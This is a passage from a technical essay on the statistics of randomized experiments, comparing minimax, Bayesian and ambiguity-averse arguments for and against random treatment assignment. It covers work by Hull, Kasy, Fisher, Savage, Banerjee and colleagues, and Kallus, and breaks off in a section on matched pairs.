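For four units, λ is 2/3. When the effect is zero and all outcomes are at a limit, the mean squared error is (2/3)² × 1/4 = 1/9. When the effect is one, every treated unit has an outcome of 1 and every untreated unit has an outcome of 0. Each unit then adds 1/2 to the bracket in the formula, so the centred estimate is (2/4) × 4 × 1/2 = 1 and the shrunken estimate is 2/3. The squared error is (1/3)², which is also 1/9. Hull proves that no other linear estimator, under any design, has a smaller worst-case error.

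Coin flips and centring improve the guarantee for four units from 1/3 to 1/4, and shrinkage improves it further to 1/9. Many experimenters will like shrinkage least of these steps. With 100 units, λ is 10/11, so a true effect of 0.50 yields estimates that average about 0.45. A reader who wants to pool several trials would first have to divide each estimate by its λ, because the biases are all toward zero and do not cancel.

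When all values in a survey lie in a known interval, Hodges and Lehmann showed in 1982, the minimax estimator for a simple random sample pulls the sample mean toward the interval's midpoint. But when the statistician knows only that the population variance is below some number, the plain sample mean is minimax, as Bickel and Lehmann (1981) prove in *A Minimax Property of the Sample Mean in Finite Populations*. Adding 1,000 to every value doesn't change the variance, so a limit on the variance gives no midpoint to shrink toward.

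### Counting the results that favour treatment

The linear estimator is still not the best one. To find the best, Sudijono and colleagues reduce the experiment to a single count. When outcomes are yes-or-no, with 1 as the good result, a unit scores 1 if its result favors the treatment, meaning that it was treated and did well or was untreated and did badly. Otherwise it scores 0.

A unit that does well only if treated always scores 1. A unit that does well only if untreated always scores 0. For a unit that treatment does not affect, the score depends on the coin and is 1 half of the time. If p units are helped by treatment, q are harmed and r are unaffected, the total score is therefore

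X = p + Bin(r, 1/2)

where Bin(r, 1/2) is the number of heads in r fair coin flips. The true effect is (p − q)/n, and the centred estimate is (2X − n)/n. The experimenter started with 2n unknown potential outcomes and now has to guess (p − q)/n from one number.

Assigning treatment by coin flips produces this distribution of X for every pattern of outcomes. To show that no other design can do better, Sudijono and colleagues let the adversary flip coins too. For each unaffected unit, the adversary sets both potential outcomes to 1 or both to 0 with equal probability. That unit's score is then a fair coin flip however the experimenter assigns treatment. The scores carry all the information about the effect, and their distribution no longer depends on the design, so the experimenter cannot beat the best guess from X.

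Hull reaches the same result by an averaging argument much like the relabelling of units in the symmetry proof. Switching a unit to the other group and replacing its potential outcomes y(1) and y(0) with 1 − y(0) and 1 − y(1) leaves its treatment effect and score unchanged and keeps its outcomes between 0 and 1. Doing this for a randomly chosen set of units turns any design into independent coin flips without raising the worst case. Unlike relabelling, these switches also randomize the number of treated units.

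The minimax estimator assigns an estimate to each possible value of X, and a computer can find these n + 1 estimates by convex optimization. For four units, the estimate is 0 when X is 2, about 0.30 when X is 3 and about 0.68 when X is 4, with the signs reversed for 1 and 0. Linear shrinkage gives 0.33 and 0.67 instead. The worst case is 0.103 for the minimax estimator and 0.111 for linear shrinkage.

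Linear shrinkage can be improved because it reaches its worst case only at the extremes, when treatment affects nobody or affects everybody in the same direction. If treatment helps two of the four units and doesn't affect the other two, the error is 1/12, well below the worst case of 1/9. The nonlinear estimator reduces the error at the extremes by allowing a larger error in some of the intermediate cases. Hull proves that its worst-case error is strictly smaller than that of linear shrinkage whenever n is more than 2. For outcomes strictly between the limits, the estimator treats a score of 0.7, for example, as 1 with probability 0.7 and as 0 otherwise, then averages the resulting estimates. The error is never larger than it is for the worst yes-or-no pattern.

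### How much the best estimator gains

For large n, Sudijono and colleagues prove that the minimax risk for outcomes between 0 and 1 is

1/n − 1.617/n^(4/3) + smaller terms

The first term is also the leading term for complete randomization with the difference in means, so the usual procedure is optimal to first order. The constant 1.617 comes from the Airy function, a standard function in physics.

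Let θ = p − q be the effect counted in units. Suppose the adversary makes θ hard to guess by drawing it at random between −k and k. The noise in 2X − n has a variance of about n. An experimenter who knows the range can shrink the estimate toward zero, which lowers the squared error by roughly n²/k². A wider range makes this reduction smaller, but it also lowers the variance by about k, because treatment must affect at least |θ| units, whose scores are not random, leaving at most n − |θ| units to contribute noise. The adversary's two losses balance when n²/k² equals k, so k is about n^(2/3). Each loss is then also about n^(2/3), and dividing by n² to return from counts to averages gives n^(−4/3).

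This term shrinks slowly relative to the first, and the gain stays noticeable in trials of ordinary size. At n = 100, Sudijono and colleagues find that complete randomization with the difference in means has a worst-case mean squared error about 40 percent larger than the minimax risk. Hull reports reductions of about 30 percent at 100 units and 15 percent at 1,000, but he uses a different baseline, comparing the nonlinear estimator with the centred one, with coin flips for both.

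The two figures for 100 units describe nearly the same gap, since an error that was cut by 30 percent was originally about 43 percent larger than the result. The choice of baseline accounts for only about 1 percent. Almost all of the gain therefore comes from the estimator, and very little from replacing complete randomization with coin flips. An experimenter who used complete randomization and the difference in means would need roughly 140 units to match the guarantee that the minimax procedure gives with 100.

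Computation isn't much of an obstacle. Hull finds a direct solver practical for populations in the low thousands, and the estimates depend only on n, so one table works for every experiment of that size with yes-or-no outcomes. The limits can be more of a problem, because all these guarantees are multiplied by (U − L)². An experimenter who measures income and sets U at ten times any plausible value gets a guarantee a hundred times weaker than a tight limit would give, whereas the difference in means can be computed without any limits.

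### Units sampled from a larger population

In a survey experiment, the experimenter recruits n units from a population of N and wants the average effect for the whole population, not just for the recruited units. Sudijono and colleagues also solve this problem, choosing the sampling scheme as well as the design and the estimator. The minimax solution is to draw a simple random sample, assign treatment by flipping a fair coin for each sampled unit, and estimate the effect with a function of the number of sampled units whose results favour treatment.

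As N grows with n fixed, the minimax risk approaches 1/(√n + 1)², which is exactly the worst case of linear shrinkage. The nonlinear estimator's advantage disappears because the noise behaves differently. When the units come from a very large population with an average effect of τ, each score is 1 with probability (1 + τ)/2, and the centred estimate has a variance of (1 − τ²)/n. Adding the shrunken estimate's squared bias gives

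(1 − λ)²τ² + λ²(1 − τ²)/n

With λ = √n/(√n + 1), the terms (1 − λ)² and λ²/n are equal, so the sum is 1/(√n + 1)² whatever the effect. For four sampled units, it is 1/9. Because the sum is no smaller in the intermediate cases, a nonlinear estimator cannot reduce the maximum by allowing more error there. The same reasoning underlies a 1950 result by Hodges and Lehmann, in which the minimax estimate of an unknown probability pulls the observed proportion toward one half by the same factor.

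### Reconciling the minimax results

Complete randomization and independent randomization can both be minimax because the theorems give the experimenter different knowledge and different choices.

| What the experimenter knows | Estimators allowed | Group sizes | Minimax design | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes lie in a symmetric set | Difference in means | Equal | Complete randomization | Kallus |
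| Unit constants lie in a symmetric set; treatment adds the same amount to every unit | Difference in means | Free | Complete randomization with equal groups | Zhao |
| Outcomes come from a symmetric class of distributions that meets further conditions | Linear | Set by the Neyman allocation | Complete randomization | Bai |
| Outcomes lie between L and U | Linear, rising one for one with the effect | Free | Coin flips, with the centred estimator | Hull |
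| Outcomes lie between L and U | Linear | Free | Coin flips, with the shrunken centred estimator | Hull |
| Outcomes lie between L and U | Any | Free | Coin flips, with the nonlinear estimator | Hull; Sudijono and colleagues |

In Zhao's setting the experimenter may let the number treated vary but must use the difference in means, which favours equal groups. Bai lets the experimenter choose among linear estimators, but Hull points out that Bai's analysis does not restrict the level of the outcomes, so there is no known midpoint to subtract. Borusyak, Hull and Munro (2026) make a similar distinction in *Robust Signal Maximization in Spillover Experiments*. In their analysis, complete or blockwise randomization suits experimenters who make no strong assumptions about how errors depend on one another, and independent randomization suits those who know that the errors are bounded.

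Limits on outcomes do not by themselves make another design better than complete randomization. Hull cites a 2026 working paper by Juan Yamin in which outcomes are bounded, but the experimenter must use the difference in means and fix the number treated. Balanced complete randomization is still minimax in that setting unless a pilot study provides useful information. No one has proved that complete randomization falls short when every estimator is allowed. Hull's proof covers only linear estimators that rise one for one with the effect. For the general case, he checked populations of moderate size by computer and found complete randomization strictly worse in each. He conjectures that this always holds.

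## Whether a rational experimenter should randomize at all

By the minimax theorems, an experimenter should assign treatments at random, but Kasy concludes that decision theory gives no reason to do so. Long before his paper, Bayesian statisticians suspected that their own theory gave no reason to randomize, and some were unhappy about it.

### The argument from averages

Suppose an experimenter knows each unit's covariates and has a prior over the ways in which outcomes might depend on them. Kasy's argument against assigning treatment by lottery then has three premises:

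1. The experimenter should judge every design by its expected loss.
2. The lottery carries no information about the outcomes and does not itself affect the loss. The expected loss of a random design is therefore the average of the expected losses of its assignments, weighted by their probabilities.
3. An average cannot be lower than the lowest number in it.

So the best single assignment does at least as well as any lottery over assignments. If no other assignment equals it, it does strictly better than any lottery that sometimes picks another. Kasy compares randomizing to adding mean-zero noise to an estimate, which causes no bias but never reduces the mean squared error.

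Kasy's example with four units removes the randomness in stages. In model 1, outcomes rise linearly with the covariate, and in model 2 they fall with its square. The last column gives the average of the errors he calculates under a prior in which units with similar covariates tend to have similar outcomes.

| Assignments in the lottery | Number | Error in model 1 | Error in model 2 | Expected error under the prior |
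|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 16 | infinite | infinite | infinite |
| At least one unit in each group | 14 | 3.2 | 20.6 | 4.1 |
| Two units in each group | 6 | 2.7 | 17.3 | 3.4 |
| One of {0, 1} and one of {2, 3} treated | 4 | 1.5 | 7.5 | 1.9 |
| {0, 3} against {1, 2} | 2 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 1.8 |

The value in the first row is infinite because one draw in eight leaves a group empty. Matching the units into pairs, as in the fourth row, already gives most of the gain.

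Both models rank the designs in the same order, which Kasy calls comforting, though he does not claim that this always happens. The ranking of individual assignments can depend on the model. Treating units 0, 2 and 3 instead of only units 0 and 2 lowers the error from 2 to 1.8 in model 1 but raises it from 10 to 12.4 in model 2. An experimenter who doesn't know which model is true has to weigh the errors under the two models against each other, and Kasy uses the prior to do this.

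How much randomizing increases expected loss depends on whether several assignments tie for the lowest. Without covariates, every assignment with equal groups has the same expected loss, so choosing among them at random doesn't increase it. If the covariate takes only a few values, the same is true within blocks of units that share a value. With a continuous covariate, no two units share a value, and the best assignment is usually unique except that the two groups can swap labels, which Kasy is happy to assign by coin flip.

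Kasy also answers several objections, including that an experiment without a lottery no longer identifies a causal effect. He proves that if the units are independent draws from a population, and the assignment depends only on their covariates, then treatment is independent of the potential outcomes among units with the same covariates. On this view, a controlled trial is enough, even if it isn't randomized. But the proof relies on randomness from the sampling. An agricultural station with 18 particular cows has no random sample, so the lottery is the only source of chance that the experimenter controls.

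Another objection is that readers may not share the prior. Kasy replies that the prior is used only to choose the assignment, and that the experimenter can still report an ordinary difference in means. He concedes that randomization tests, which compare the observed result with those that other assignments would have given, require random assignment, but he thinks decision theory does not justify such tests. Someone who wants to run one can choose at random among assignments with a low expected error.

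### Student, Fisher and the Bayesians

Student complained in 1938 about continuing with a field layout that looks misleading. Fisher put the opposite case in a letter to Harold Jeffreys, a leading Bayesian, on 30 May of that year. He asks Jeffreys to imagine that the Devil chooses the yields of the plots. If the experimenter then randomizes the treatments in a suitable way, the experiment is unbiased and the significance test is valid, whatever yields the Devil chose. Fisher is defending the procedure that produces the layout, whereas Student was judging the particular layout it produced. In *Fisher's Game with the Devil*, Senn (1994) builds a defence of randomized clinical trials on Fisher's argument.

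Fisher did not always keep to this. In 1952 Savage asked him what he would do if the random draw produced a Knut Vik square, a Latin square with a regular, systematic pattern. As Savage recalls in *The Foundations of Statistical Inference* (1962), Fisher thought he would draw again, and that ideally someone should develop a theory that excluded regular squares. Fisher's answer concedes much of Student's argument, because chance selection is no reason to use a layout that the experimenter can see is bad.

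According to Savage (1962), in *Subjective Probability and Statistical Practice*, an ideal subjectivist would not need to randomize and would simply choose the layout he expected to learn the most from. But a year earlier Savage had written of the view that randomization has no value that it "does not sound right; and it is not right", a remark that Kadane and Seidenfeld quote at the start of their discussion in *Randomization in a Bayesian Perspective* (1999). He thought real people need to randomize because they are vague about their priors and tempted to deceive themselves, and perhaps because an investigation usually concerns more than one person.

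Kadane and Seidenfeld reject one common defence of randomization, that it supports a randomization test, because such a test depends on results that could have occurred but did not. Under the likelihood principle, which Bayesians accept, the evidence depends only on how probable each hypothesis makes the observed data. Kadane and Seidenfeld have more sympathy for Savage's point about other people. *In Defense of Randomization* cites them as observing that some experiments are meant to prove a hypothesis to others.

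The statistician David Cox had made the same point to Savage in the discussion of his lecture. Cox said that experimenters who use all their private knowledge may well get the most precise estimate, but outsiders who lack that knowledge cannot rule out a large systematic error. Savage agreed with the aim of convincing outsiders but doubted how far randomization achieves it, because they will also see the assignment it produced. If chance puts the young rabbits in one group and the old ones in the other, nobody should ignore the imbalance.

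His example was a trial of a pelt vitamin on thirty animals that differ in seven ways, including age, colour, weight and whether they were born wild. Suppose each characteristic divides the animals in half and the seven are unrelated. If the animals are split at random into two groups of fifteen, there is about a two-thirds chance that, for at least one characteristic, ten or more of the fifteen animals of one kind end up in the same group. With 3,000 animals, the chance that any of the seven divides as unevenly as 55 to 45 is below one in a million. Cox concluded that randomization is very useful in large and moderate experiments and not much good in very small ones, and Savage's own argument leads to the same conclusion. Another speaker, E. D. van Rest, objected that randomization also averages out unknown errors in small experiments, only less effectively.

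Philosophers continued this debate in the 1980s. *Randomization in Experimental Design* (1982), a Stanford dissertation, argues that the Bayesian case rests on a faulty analysis. It holds that a convincing experiment should allow many allocations that look equally informative, and that choosing among them at random keeps hidden differences between them from influencing the experimenter's choice. Urbach, in *Randomization and the design of experiments* (1985), saw no advantage in random allocation and recommended a Bayesian approach instead. The two positions are closer than they sound, because if the allocations do look equally good, Kasy's argument gives no reason not to choose among them at random.

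Savage also asked why, if randomizing can improve the design, nobody randomizes the analysis. He answered that readers can each analyse the published data in the way they think best, so they need no compromise. Minimax theory gives a different reason. *A Design-Based Minimax Theory for Network Experiments* (2026) proves that randomness beyond the treatment assignment never lowers the minimax risk. Instead of reporting one of several estimates at random, the experimenter can report their average, which does at least as well under squared error. The experimenter cannot average assignments in the same way, because a cow given one feeding plan does not reveal what it would have yielded under another.

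### The order of moves

Kasy extends his argument to the worst case, and this is where he parts company with Wald. The two criteria contain the same losses and take the maximum at different points:

Wald: max over states of (average over assignments of the loss)

Kasy: average over assignments of (max over states of the loss)

Wald's criterion uses the same state for every assignment in the lottery, while Kasy's uses the worst state for each assignment, so Wald's figure can never exceed Kasy's. The following results are for the game in which two of the four units have an outcome of 1 and the other two have 0.

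| Design | Worst case chosen before the draw | Worst case chosen after the draw |
|---|---|---|
| One partition | 1 | 1 |
| Two partitions, equally likely | 1/2 | 1 |
| Complete randomization | 1/3 | 1 |

Kasy's premises are sound for a single prior. For the worst case, his second premise holds only because he lets the adversary choose a pattern after seeing the random draw. Every partition has some pattern that defeats it, so randomizing achieves nothing against such an adversary.

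Kasy's two models cannot show whether it matters when the adversary moves. Model 2 gives an error at least as large as model 1 for all fourteen assignments that leave no group empty, so it is the worst case whether the adversary moves early or late, and complete randomization scores 17.3 either way. Randomizing helps only when different assignments have different worst states. The hospital pattern, for example, causes a large error only for the balanced partition.

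Both figures are correct. Wald's 1/3 bounds the squared error averaged over the lottery, for any fixed pattern, and Kasy's 1 is the largest squared error possible once the experimenter has a particular assignment. Which one to use depends on when someone evaluates the experiment and what they know then.

### Doctors, referees, regulators and self-doubt

A blinded trial is the clearest case for Wald's order. Critics of Fisher's game object that Nature is not malevolent and that an experimenter who knows something about Nature should use it. Senn replies that an experimenter who blinds a trial already fears deception by an intelligence, if only somebody's subconscious. He also argues that patients should be free to read the protocol and that the experimenter should treat nothing in it as secret. The possible deceiver therefore knows the design but not the random draw.

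In one of Senn's games, a doctor measures an asthma patient's breathing on eight occasions, four with a drug and four with a placebo. The experimenter announces that a coin flip will decide between one sequence and the same sequence with drug and placebo swapped. A doctor who wants to mislead can report 3.5 litres on the four occasions that share one treatment and 2.5 on the other four. The estimate is then off by a litre however the coin lands, and the t-statistic is infinite because the readings do not vary within either group. If the experimenter instead draws from all 70 sequences with four of each treatment, these readings have only a 1 in 70 chance of favouring the drug this perfectly, and the mean squared error falls from 1 to 1/7. But randomization does not help if the doctor can guess the treatment from its side effects, because the doctor can then choose the readings to match.

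Referees are harder to classify because they read the paper after the lottery. In *A Theory of Experimenters*, Banerjee, Chassang and colleagues (2020) assume that the adversary cannot see the lottery's outcome. They defended this assumption in the 2017 working paper of the same title by remarking that referees typically complain about the research design, not about why a particular person ended up in the control group, unless the groups differ greatly on a covariate the referee thinks important. They deal with referees often, but they offer no data for this observation.

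The number of referees also matters. Suppose three referees each suspect that a different partition of the four units separates the high outcomes from the low ones. Before the draw, each expects a squared error of 1/3 from complete randomization. After the draw, one expects an error of 1 and the other two expect none. If the editor sends the paper to one of the three without looking at the draw, Wald's order applies. If all three read it and any of them can block it, one will always object, so Kasy's figure of 1 is the relevant one.

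A regulator usually judges the protocol before anyone is assigned, which favours Wald. Senn adds that random assignment guarantees to outsiders that the investigator is not using hidden covariates to improve the results. Banerjee and colleagues doubt that such suspicion explains randomization, since a Bayesian regulator could dictate a well-balanced assignment. But the regulator would then need to know whatever the investigator knows about the patients. *When Representative Samples Produce Worse Outcomes* (2026) makes the related point that Bayesian design is not feasible when the designer and the decision maker have different information, or when regulations require frequentist methods.

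Before the random draw, an experimenter who merely doubts herself can reason as Wald does. Afterwards, she has a particular assignment, and the same doubts apply to it alone. She benefits from randomizing only if she is prepared to keep whatever assignment she draws.

### An experimenter with a sceptical audience

Economists model this kind of doubt with maxmin expected utility, which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler axiomatized in 1989. The decision maker has a range of priors and chooses the option whose lowest expected utility across them is highest. Suppose an urn holds red and black balls in unknown proportions, and a correct guess about the next ball pays 1. If her priors run from nearly all red to nearly all black, either guess is worth almost nothing in the worst case, but letting a fair coin pick the colour is worth 1/2 under every prior. Ambiguity aversion can thus make her strictly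 prefer a lottery to every option it might select, which a Bayesian with one prior never does.

Banerjee and colleagues apply the idea to an experimenter who must recommend one of two policies for a whole population, after testing them on N people. Each outcome is a success or a failure, and the payoff is the population's success rate under the chosen policy. A design and a rule for choosing the policy together have the value

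λ × (expected payoff under the experimenter's prior) + (1 − λ) × (lowest expected payoff under any prior in the audience)

The audience might be a drug regulator, the people at a seminar, or the experimenter having second thoughts. Its members must disagree, because if they all held the same prior, the formula would reduce to a Bayesian calculation with a mixture of two priors, and Kasy's argument would apply again.

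When λ is 1, the experimenter is an ordinary Bayesian, and for every prior some deterministic assignment is optimal. For almost all priors under which every data point is worth having, one deterministic assignment remains uniquely optimal when λ is slightly below 1. So for a given sample size, a little concern for the audience is not enough to justify randomizing.

With λ fixed below 1, the result reverses as the sample grows. Banerjee and colleagues compare each experiment with the first-best, the payoff of someone who knew which policy was better. The optimal experiment falls short of it by at most √(1/N). Every deterministic experiment falls short by more than (1 − λ)ξ, where ξ is a positive number that measures how sceptical the audience is. Randomization must therefore be optimal once

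N > 1 / ((1 − λ)²ξ²)

In their example ξ is 1/8. An experimenter who gives the audience half of the weight must randomize once there are more than 256 participants. With a tenth of the weight on the audience, the figure is 6,400. These thresholds are cautious, since they come from an upper limit on the loss, and a lottery may be best in smaller samples too. (The working paper had √(ln 2/N) for the first bound and ξ alone for the second.)

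A standard trial that treats a random half of the participants and adopts the policy with the higher success rate also stays within √(1/N) of the first-best under every prior. The experimenter need not know λ or the audience's opinions. The guarantee is loose in small samples. With 100 people, the success rate is guaranteed only to be within 10 percentage points of the first-best, compared with 1 point for 10,000 people.

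All this depends on an assumption that Banerjee and colleagues call limited extrapolation. For any assignment, someone in the audience must still expect to lose at least ξ after learning the exact success rate of each kind of person in the experiment under the treatment they received. This sceptic must also be among the audience members who expect the least even from the right policy.

The paper's example shows what such a sceptic believes. An experimenter chooses 50 of 100 patients and treats them. The sceptic thinks every patient has an even chance of recovery with or without treatment, except that the other 50, if treated, would either all recover or all fail to recover, with equal probability. Treating everybody would then give an expected recovery rate of 75 or 25 percent, and treating nobody would give 50 percent. Someone who knew which case was true could choose the better option and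 average 62.5 percent. The experiment treats none of the other 50, so the sceptic can't tell which case is true and can expect only 50 percent, a loss of 12.5 points, or 1/8. A lottery would almost surely have picked some of those 50 for treatment, and under this belief the outcome for any one of them would reveal which case is true.

The assumption is strong because it requires that, for every possible assignment, somebody worries about almost exactly the people left untreated, even if those people have nothing recognizable in common. If the audience worries only about age, sex and a few other traits, a carefully balanced deterministic assignment can satisfy everybody. Banerjee and colleagues accept that the number of types of people must grow with N, since otherwise a large deterministic experiment could try both treatments on every type. They also have to exclude a sceptic who is certain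 that both policies always fail. That prior would be the worst case and would make every experiment worthless, which is the problem Savage found with minimax loss in his ladder example. An alternative version of the model, based on regret, doesn't need to exclude this sceptic, because someone certain that both policies fail expects no regret from choosing either one.

The model fits much of how people run experiments. Early medical studies test toxicity on a few healthy volunteers without randomizing, and firms try out new machinery on their best teams. Drug companies seeking approval randomize, and so do online advertisers, who have to convince only themselves but have plenty of data. In the model, assigning treatments by time of day or alphabetical order can't replace a lottery, because some sceptic can always suspect that pattern.

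But a model can fit what experimenters do without showing that they should do it. Kasy treats the Bayesian theorem as advice to experimenters, whereas Banerjee and colleagues treat it as a sign that expected utility describes experimenters badly. They note that researchers spend time and money persuading partners to accept a lottery, which they would not do if they were indifferent. Kasy could agree with that and still think the researchers mistaken. On the normative question, the model implies that an experimenter does better with a lottery if they have to satisfy people with conflicting priors and have a large enough sample.

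### Objections after the draw

The same assumption causes a difficulty after the lottery. If every assignment leaves some sceptic uninformed, so does the one drawn. The 2016 draft of *A Theory of Experimenters* acknowledges that parties with different priors can agree on the procedure beforehand but disagree about its result. It connects this with a known weakness of preferences like maxmin, under which a plan that looks best in advance may not look best later. The published version also acknowledges that someone who examines the realized assignment may well find fault with it.

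A sceptic who objects at that stage may still be consistent. She accepted the lottery because, on average, it was nearly as good for her as knowing the truth, but she would always have preferred an assignment of her own. The remedy is to bind everyone to the result, as in settling a dispute by coin toss. That leaves open whether they should feel bound when the draw is visibly bad, and Fisher apparently did not.

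How often this happens depends on how many separate worries the audience has relative to the number of units. Seven worries are too many for thirty animals but not for 3,000. In the model, someone in the audience can always object because the number of worries grows with the sample size, which is true of few real committees.

For smaller experiments, the experimenter can ask stakeholders what worries them before the draw and block on those factors. Van Rest said much the same about Fisher's rejected square, arguing that the only reason to throw it away was that nobody had recognized the pattern before starting. Banerjee and colleagues suggest drawing several assignments and letting the stakeholders choose among them, which gives up little protection if the number of draws is limited. In the working paper, the stakeholders could pick the assignment they liked. According to the published version,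 if they state their preferences first, the experimenter can simulate the whole procedure and carry out an exact randomization test, and nobody has to approve the particular assignment that results.

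## Designs for partly known links between covariates and outcomes

Most experimenters know more about outcomes than a symmetric uncertainty set reflects. A teacher expects pupils who scored well last year to score well again, and a doctor expects older patients to recover more slowly. Beliefs like these rule out some outcome patterns, so the adversary has fewer to choose from. Kallus shows how the minimax design changes as the uncertainty set shrinks.

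### A matrix for what the experimenter believes

With equal groups, the error depends only on the midpoint of each unit's two potential outcomes. Kallus splits this midpoint into a part mᵢ that the covariates predict and an unpredictable remainder. If units are independent, the remainder adds the same amount to the mean squared error under every design, so designs differ only in the error from the predictable part. The figures below include only that error unless otherwise noted.

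A matrix K, with a row and a column for each unit, describes the possible values of m. A large positive Kᵢⱼ means that units i and j tend to have high or low outcomes together, and a zero means that one tells the experimenter nothing about the other. The uncertainty set contains every pattern of the form

m = K^(1/2) w, with Σwᵢ² ≤ C

where K^(1/2) is the matrix whose square is K. This set is an ellipsoid, long in the directions the experimenter finds plausible and thin in the others. The worst-case error is

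(4C/n²) × the largest eigenvalue of K^(1/2) Q K^(1/2)

As before, Q records how often the design puts each pair of units in the same group. The experimenter's beliefs enter only through K, and the design enters only through Q.

If K is the identity matrix, the ellipsoid is a ball, no direction is more plausible than another, and complete randomization is minimax. If the experimenter is sure of the pattern v and unsure only of its size, Kᵢⱼ = vᵢvⱼ and the ellipsoid is a line segment. The best design is then the single partition that makes the two groups' totals of v as nearly equal as possible. For most other matrices, the ellipsoid has several long axes, and a partition that balances outcomes along one may leave them unbalanced along another. The minimax design then randomizes over several partitions, and Kallus calls it the mixed-strategy optimal design.

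### Why two covariates call for a lottery

In the earlier example of four units with covariate values 0, 1, 2 and 3, suppose that units 0 and 3 smoke. Each outcome is *a* times the covariate, plus *b* if the unit smokes. The experimenter knows only that *a*² + *b*² is at most 1.

| Partition | Gap in the covariate | Gap in the share of smokers | Worst-case error |
|---|---|---|---|
| {0, 3} and {1, 2} | 0 | 1 | 1 |
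| {0, 2} and {1, 3} | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| {0, 1} and {2, 3} | 2 | 0 | 4 |

Always using {0, 3} against {1, 2} does badly if smoking matters, and always using {0, 2} against {1, 3} does badly if the covariate matters. Choosing between these two partitions with equal probability gives an error of (a² + b²)/2, which is at most 1/2. Complete randomization has a worst-case error of 5/3 because a third of the time it produces the partition with a gap of 2.

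So even someone who is certain that outcomes are linear should randomize over partitions here, as well as flip a coin to decide which group gets the treatment. Kallus shows that this is generally true with two or more covariates. Kallus stresses the point because a 2020 paper by Johansson, Rubin and Schultzberg had presented a single partition as the optimal design. There are exceptions, such as when one partition balances every covariate exactly.

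A Bayesian would see no gain from the lottery. If a and b are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the expected error is 1 for either of the two better partitions and for a lottery between them. Under a prior with covariance K, the expected error is the sum of the eigenvalues of K^(1/2) Q K^(1/2), and a lottery can't lower that sum below the best partition's. The worst-case error depends only on the largest eigenvalue, which a lottery can reduce by spreading the same total more evenly across the eigenvalues. Kasy and Wald disagree for the same reason, but here the same matrix K can define either the prior or the uncertainty set.

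### Kernels

With 40 units, K has 1,600 entries, too many to fill in by hand. A kernel is a formula that computes each entry from the covariates of the two units, and the choice of kernel determines which relationships between covariates and outcomes the design guards against.

The linear kernel multiplies the two units' values on each covariate and adds up the products. The resulting set contains only straight-line relationships. A polynomial kernel of degree 2, (1 + x·x′/2)², where x·x′ is the linear kernel, also allows curves and interactions, such as smoking doing more harm to older patients. The Gaussian kernel, exp(−distance²), assumes only that units with similar covariates have similar expected outcomes. It links units at distance 1 with a strength of 0.37, and units at distance 2 with a strength of only 0.02.

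Functions built from the Gaussian kernel can approximate any continuous relationship. In the earlier paper on a priori balance, Kallus proves that estimates from designs based on such a kernel still converge to the true effect as the sample grows, even if the real relationship lies outside the assumed set. A polynomial kernel lacks this guarantee. But the Gaussian kernel is sensitive to the covariates' units. If the experimenter records age in days instead of decades, hardly any two patients count as similar, K is almost the identity matrix, and the design is close to complete randomization. Kallus advises rescaling the covariates first, for example by their standard deviations.

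A narrower set of possible relationships allows much better balance. If the relationship has r terms, such as r covariates in a linear model, the squared imbalance of the best partition of n units falls roughly as 2^(−2n/r). Kallus's argument for this rate is heuristic and relies on the enormous number of possible partitions. With 40 units and four terms, the factor is about one in a million. With ten covariates, their squares and all their pairwise interactions, the 65 terms give a factor of 0.43, so 40 units are too few to balance them well.

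Kallus also tried the method on records of 442 diabetes patients, adding an imaginary treatment that reduced everyone's disease score by the same amount. When the designs balanced the four most predictive covariates, the best partitions under the linear and quadratic kernels had about 40 percent of the variance of complete randomization. With all ten covariates, this fell to about 35 percent. The figure for rerandomization rose from 53 percent with four covariates to 60 percent with ten, and blocking and matched pairs also did worse with ten. The linear and quadratic designs each used a single partition, so they lacked the minimax guarantee, but this did not worsen their performance on these data.

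### Putting a number on doubt

Suppose the experimenter thinks the four units' outcomes lie on a line through 0, 1, 2 and 3, multiplied by a slope a between −1 and 1, but doesn't fully trust this guess. Kallus's remedy is to replace K with K + λI, which adds a number λ to every diagonal entry. The set then also contains departures from the line of any shape, with the limit

a² + (sum of squared departures)/λ ≤ 1

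With λ = 1, the adversary can set the slope to zero and move each unit's outcome up or down by 1/2. This can produce the hospital pattern (1, 0, 0, 1), since adding the same amount to every outcome makes no difference. With λ = 4, the adversary can move each outcome by 1. The minimax lottery can be worked out exactly for four units.

| λ | Probability of {0, 3} and {1, 2} | Probability of {0, 2} and {1, 3} | Probability of {0, 1} and {2, 3} | Worst case of this lottery | Worst case of {0, 3} and {1, 2} alone | Worst case of complete randomization |
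|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.67 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0.67 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 10 | 5/12 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 4.17 | 10 | 5 |

As λ increases, the lottery approaches complete randomization, which gives each partition a probability of 1/3. The lottery includes the partition with the largest gap only when λ exceeds 1. Allowing for moderate doubt also adds fairly little error if the guess is exactly right. In that case, the slope is 1 and the lottery for λ = 1 has an error of 1/3, compared with zero for the balanced partition and 1.67 for complete randomization. Choosing λ is hard because no outcomes exist yet from which to estimate it.

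Changing the criterion instead of the set can also lead to an intermediate design. *The Optimality of Blocking Designs in Equally and Unequally Allocated Randomized Experiments* (Azriel, Krieger and Kapelner, 2022) compares three ways of treating the influences that the covariates don't capture. Taking the worst case over them leads to complete randomization, and averaging over them leads to a single, perfectly balanced assignment. The third criterion, keeping the error low in all but the unluckiest cases, calls for a design between these two, and the paper proves that blocking has the right amount of randomness in large samples.

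### Approximating the best lottery

Four units have only three partitions, but 40 units can be split into equal halves in about 69 billion ways. There is always an optimal lottery that uses at most n(n − 1) of these partitions, or 1,560 for 40 units, but finding them is hard. Even with one covariate, the task includes the problem of dividing a list of numbers into two halves with nearly equal sums. That problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly.

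Kallus therefore approximates the lottery with semidefinite programs, which are optimization problems over matrices with no negative eigenvalues. Standard software solves them efficiently. One program finds the best Q among matrices with ones on the diagonal, rows that sum to zero and no negative eigenvalues. Every lottery's Q has these properties, but a matrix with them need not come from a lottery. To turn this Q into a design, the experimenter draws one normal random number for each unit, with correlations given by Q, and treats the half of the units with the highest numbers.

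The other program starts from a list of partitions that are each well balanced and finds the best probabilities for them. It can cap each partition's probability, which matters if the experimenter wants to run a randomization test. Because this program searches only some of the possible lotteries, its worst case is an upper bound on the true minimax value. The optimum of the program without the lottery requirement is a lower bound, so the difference between the two is the most that a better lottery could reduce the worst case.

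### When matched pairs help

Matched pairs are hard to place between a single partition and complete randomization. Their error is

(4/n²) × the sum over pairs of (mᵢ − mⱼ)²

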